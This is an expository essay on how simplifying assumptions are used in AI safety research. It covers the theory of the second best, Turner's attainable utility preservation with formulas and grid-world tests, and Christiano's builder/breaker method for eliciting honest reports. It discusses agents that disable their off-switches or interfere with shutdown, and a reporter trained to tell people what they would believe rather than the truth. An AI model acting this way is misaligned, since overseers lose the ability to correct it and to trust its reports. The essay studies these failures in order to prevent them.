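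| Fixed tax on tea | Best tax on coffee | Removing a coffee tax does harm if the tax is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | – |
| 10% | 4.6% | 9.6% |
| 100% | 26.1% | 61.0% |

So a government that abolished a 9 per cent tax on coffee would make people worse off, even though coffee should have no tax in an ideal economy.

The theorem is about markets, but its warning also applies to agents. An ideal agent has the right utility function, predicts the results of its actions accurately and chooses the action with the highest expected utility. If the utility function is wrong, choosing the highest-scoring action may no longer be best. An agent with the true function should optimise as hard as possible, but with the proxies that Gao and colleagues tested, the true score eventually fell as optimisation continued.

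An agent with a flawed function need not always optimise less, since some errors leave the ranking of outcomes unchanged. As Lipsey stresses, the effect of any one change depends on the circumstances, so designers need to know what kind of errors the agent's function has.

Policy makers often cannot tell which way to adjust an ideal rule. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that they should then follow the rule anyway. He assumed that each step away from the best policy does more harm than the one before, so if they are equally likely to step in the right or wrong direction, they lose more on average than they gain. Lipsey replied that this is an argument for leaving existing policy as it is, because actual governments do not start from the ideal rule. He also rejected Ng's assumption about harm, which would imply that a high enough tax on peanuts could reduce a whole community's welfare to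 zero.

Ng's argument would not justify optimising a flawed proxy without limit, because the developer often knows which direction is safer. On Ng's assumptions, a policy maker who knows which direction to move, but not how far, can be sure of gaining from a small enough step. If a developer expects the proxy's errors to grow with optimisation, this suggests stopping somewhat earlier, though not by how much.

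### Robustness

Instead of assuming that a result will carry over, researchers can relax the assumption by degrees and see whether the result survives. *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes a common view that an idealisation is harmless if replacing it with the truth would hardly change the model's predictions. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, assumes that particles have no volume and do not attract one another. Johannes van der Waals added two numbers, a for the attraction and b for the volume:

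(P + an²/V²)(V − nb) = nRT

If a and b are both zero, the equation becomes the ideal gas law. The extra terms make little difference at low pressure and high temperature, so physicists can rely on the simpler law under those conditions.

A small error in an assumption can still cause a large error in the result. Bakshi shows this with an example from the philosopher John Norton. Without air, a falling stone's speed after t seconds is gt. With a little air resistance, such as μ = 0.01 when g = 10, it is (g/μ)(1 − e^(−μt)).

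| Time | Speed without air | Speed with air |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 | 9.95 |
| 100 seconds | 1,000 | 632 |
| 500 seconds | 5,000 | 993 |

The resistance is the same in every row, but ignoring it is harmless over one second and disastrous over several minutes. Similarly, the same error in a utility function can go from harmless to disastrous as the agent optimises harder. A good test therefore has to vary how hard the agent optimises as well as how wrong its utility function is.

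Some results change suddenly when a quantity reaches zero. Luo and Chua give an example from cosmology, where curved space does not turn smoothly into flat space as a constant approaches zero, because the energy jumps. The agent that counted indivisible atoms acted the same way however unlikely it thought they were to exist, but at a probability of exactly zero it would have no reason to prefer any action. Leaving a possible utility function out of a robot's prior also differs from giving it a tiny probability, since evidence can raise a tiny probability but not zero.

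When researchers cannot relax an assumption gradually, they may be able to reach the same conclusion without it. Early models of black holes assumed perfect symmetry and predicted singularities, places where the theory breaks down. Many physicists suspected that the singularities resulted from the symmetry. Roger Penrose and Stephen Hawking then proved that singularities occur under much more general conditions. In work on the shutdown problem, Thornley similarly dropped the two utility functions and found that the incentive to interfere with the button remained.

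### How a given utility function led to attainable utility preservation

In *Problem relaxation as a tactic*, Turner describes how he used a given utility function to find a design that doesn't need one. In 2018 he was looking for a way to measure an agent's side effects, and had convinced himself that no clean measure existed. An agent that tried to avoid every change in the world would stop people from breaking their own vases, while one that avoided only the changes that counted as its fault might blackmail people into breaking vases for it.

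He tried assuming unlimited computing power, then a perfect model of the world, but neither helped. When he assumed that somebody had written down a utility function for human preferences, it seemed almost obvious that an agent has a bad impact if it reduces how much of that utility it could still achieve. Since nobody has that function, he asked what would happen if the agent avoided changing its ability to achieve any of a large number of goals.

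Turner and colleagues call the resulting method attainable utility preservation. The designers give the agent a main reward function R, which may be wrong, and a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁ to R_N. Let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most long-run reward the agent could get under Rᵢ if it took action a in situation s. The penalty for an action compares it with doing nothing, written ∅:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

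To make the penalty independent of the size of the auxiliary rewards, they divide it by the total the agent could get after doing nothing:

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent's new reward is then:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a)/Scale(s)

Suppose a factory robot has to deliver a part, and the quickest route goes through an expensive machine. The auxiliary goals are making widgets, painting and sweeping, and λ is 0.67, the value Turner and colleagues normally used.

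| Action | Main reward | Attainable: widgets / painting / sweeping | Penalty ÷ scale | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 10 / 6 / 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive through the machine | 1 | 2 / 6 / 4 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Drive round it | 0.9 | 9.5 / 5.5 / 4 | 0.05 | 0.87 |

The robot drives around the machine even though nobody told it the machine was valuable. It only has to notice that a broken machine makes widgets harder to produce.

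If R were certainly correct, λ should be zero, because any penalty would only distort the agent's choices. Turner and colleagues say that λ loosely expresses how wrong the designers think R might be. Their method therefore fits the theorem of the second best, since the agent gives up some of a main reward that may be wrong. They suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. In their experiments, an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task, because finishing ended the episode and left it unable to achieve any auxiliary goal.

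### What the grid worlds added

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five small grid worlds. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off-switch, rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt only to put it back, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. They chose the auxiliary rewards at random. They also changed one part of the method at a time to find out which parts mattered.

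| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward-seeking agent | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Full method | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Penalises only decreases | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Compares with the starting situation | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Compares with never having acted | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
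| Does not plan ahead | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |

The third row matters because Turner's answer to the simplified problem counted only decreases in attainable utility. An agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to achieve nearly any goal, so penalising decreases alone does not discourage it from doing so. The full method also penalises increases. The definition he reached with a given utility function identified harm, but it did not ensure that people could correct the agent.

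The agent in the last row fails because harm can take time to appear. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth 1 at each step, and each step counts for 0.996 of the one before. Staying on is then worth 250 if the agent disables the off switch now, and 249 if it does nothing for one step and disables the switch at the next. The penalty is only 1, although the agent would lose its entire future if it were shut down. Turner and colleagues fixed this by having the agent compare what would happen over several steps if it kept doing nothing.

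Assuming a given utility function helped Turner find the idea, but the evidence for the method comes from tests in which the agent did not have that function. Most surprisingly, as few as five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent side effects. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes with the ability to achieve others, including the right one.

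That may be less true outside a grid world. In a world with little except a crate and a few walls, a random reward is likely to depend on where the crate is. In a factory, random rewards might mostly concern things nobody cares about. Turner and colleagues suggest using auxiliary goals related to the task in more realistic environments, but did not test this. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, list three further limitations: the agent must calculate its best result for every auxiliary goal, designers have no principled way to choose λ, and nothing guarantees how often the agent will do harm. They extend the penalty to other kinds of score. Turner says the method has loopholes, though not obvious ones.

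Turner advises simplifying a problem until one can make progress, while leaving some of the difficulty in place. He warns that this won't work for a badly posed problem, such as free will. *Relaxation-Based Search, From Everyday Life To Unfamiliar Territory* recommends ignoring the constraints that will be easy to satisfy and keeping the hardest. For example, someone planning a trip home for Christmas should find a flight first and worry about packing later. Turner did nearly the opposite when he assumed away the problem of specifying human values. This was reasonable because he was looking for a definition of impact. A finished plan would still have required solving the hardest part.

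### Builder and breaker

Christiano and colleagues use simplified settings to reject designs. They describe their research method as a game between a builder, who proposes a way to train a system, and a breaker, who looks for a case in which it would fail. They are looking for a training method for which they cannot think of any such case, however hard they try.

In the SmartVault example, the builder wants to train a "reporter" that uses the predictor's internal information to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there. The builder proposes to train it on easy cases, where people are sure of the answer, and hopes it will also answer honestly in harder ones.

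The breaker describes a case in which the predictor and the people both reason using Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The builder then has to say what the reporter should do, which is to translate, for instance by finding the diamond's position in the predictor's network and working out whether a person would describe that position as inside the vault. But training might instead produce a reporter that works out what a person would believe after watching the video. The two reporters give the same answers in every easy case. When the camera shows a fake diamond that nobody could recognize as fake, the reporter that translates answers that the diamond has gone, and the other answers that it is still there. Since both would do equally well in training, the breaker wins the round.

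Christiano and colleagues admit that real predictors are much messier than a Bayes net. But they think a predictor could be a Bayes net, and they require a training method to work in every possible case, however unlikely. Failure in this unrealistic setting is therefore enough for them to reject the proposal. They also expect honest reporting to be harder in messier systems. Success in the simple setting would be only a first step, and they expect to need experiments eventually.

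By the same standard, the loopholes in attainable utility preservation would be enough to reject it, but Turner thinks they were no reason to start again. The disagreement is partly about what the results are for. A worst-case standard makes sense for a system that might search for weaknesses in its own oversight, because such a system may find even a rare weakness. It is less helpful to a developer who has to choose between two imperfect methods this year and needs to know how often each fails. Even a proposal that survives the game is not proven safe, since the breaker may have missed something.

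### What an author should state

A commenter on Turner's post described a key skill in AI safety as moving between asking whether we could solve a problem under some assumption and asking whether we can make that assumption. An author who publishes an answer to the first question can make the second much easier for others to answer by stating the assumption, which part of the result depends on it, and what would make it false.

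*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) first shows in simulations that an agent accepts correction in several toy universes, then proves the result for a broader range of universes. The agent might rewrite its reward function into an equivalent one, which would complicate the proof, so the paper considers only a version that leaves its reward function untouched whenever one of its best actions allows this. The paper also states the condition a universe must meet for the proof to hold, so readers know what to check before applying the theorem.

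For attainable utility preservation, such a statement might look like this:

| Assumption | What depends on it | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can always do nothing, and this is safe | The penalty, which compares every action with doing nothing | A car on a motorway, where doing nothing causes a crash |
| The ability to achieve the auxiliary goals goes with the ability to achieve the right one | The claim that designers need not know the right goal | Harm that leaves all the auxiliary goals as easy to achieve as before |
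| The agent predicts the results of its actions correctly over the period it considers | The success in the off-switch test | A wrong prediction, or harm that appears only after that period |
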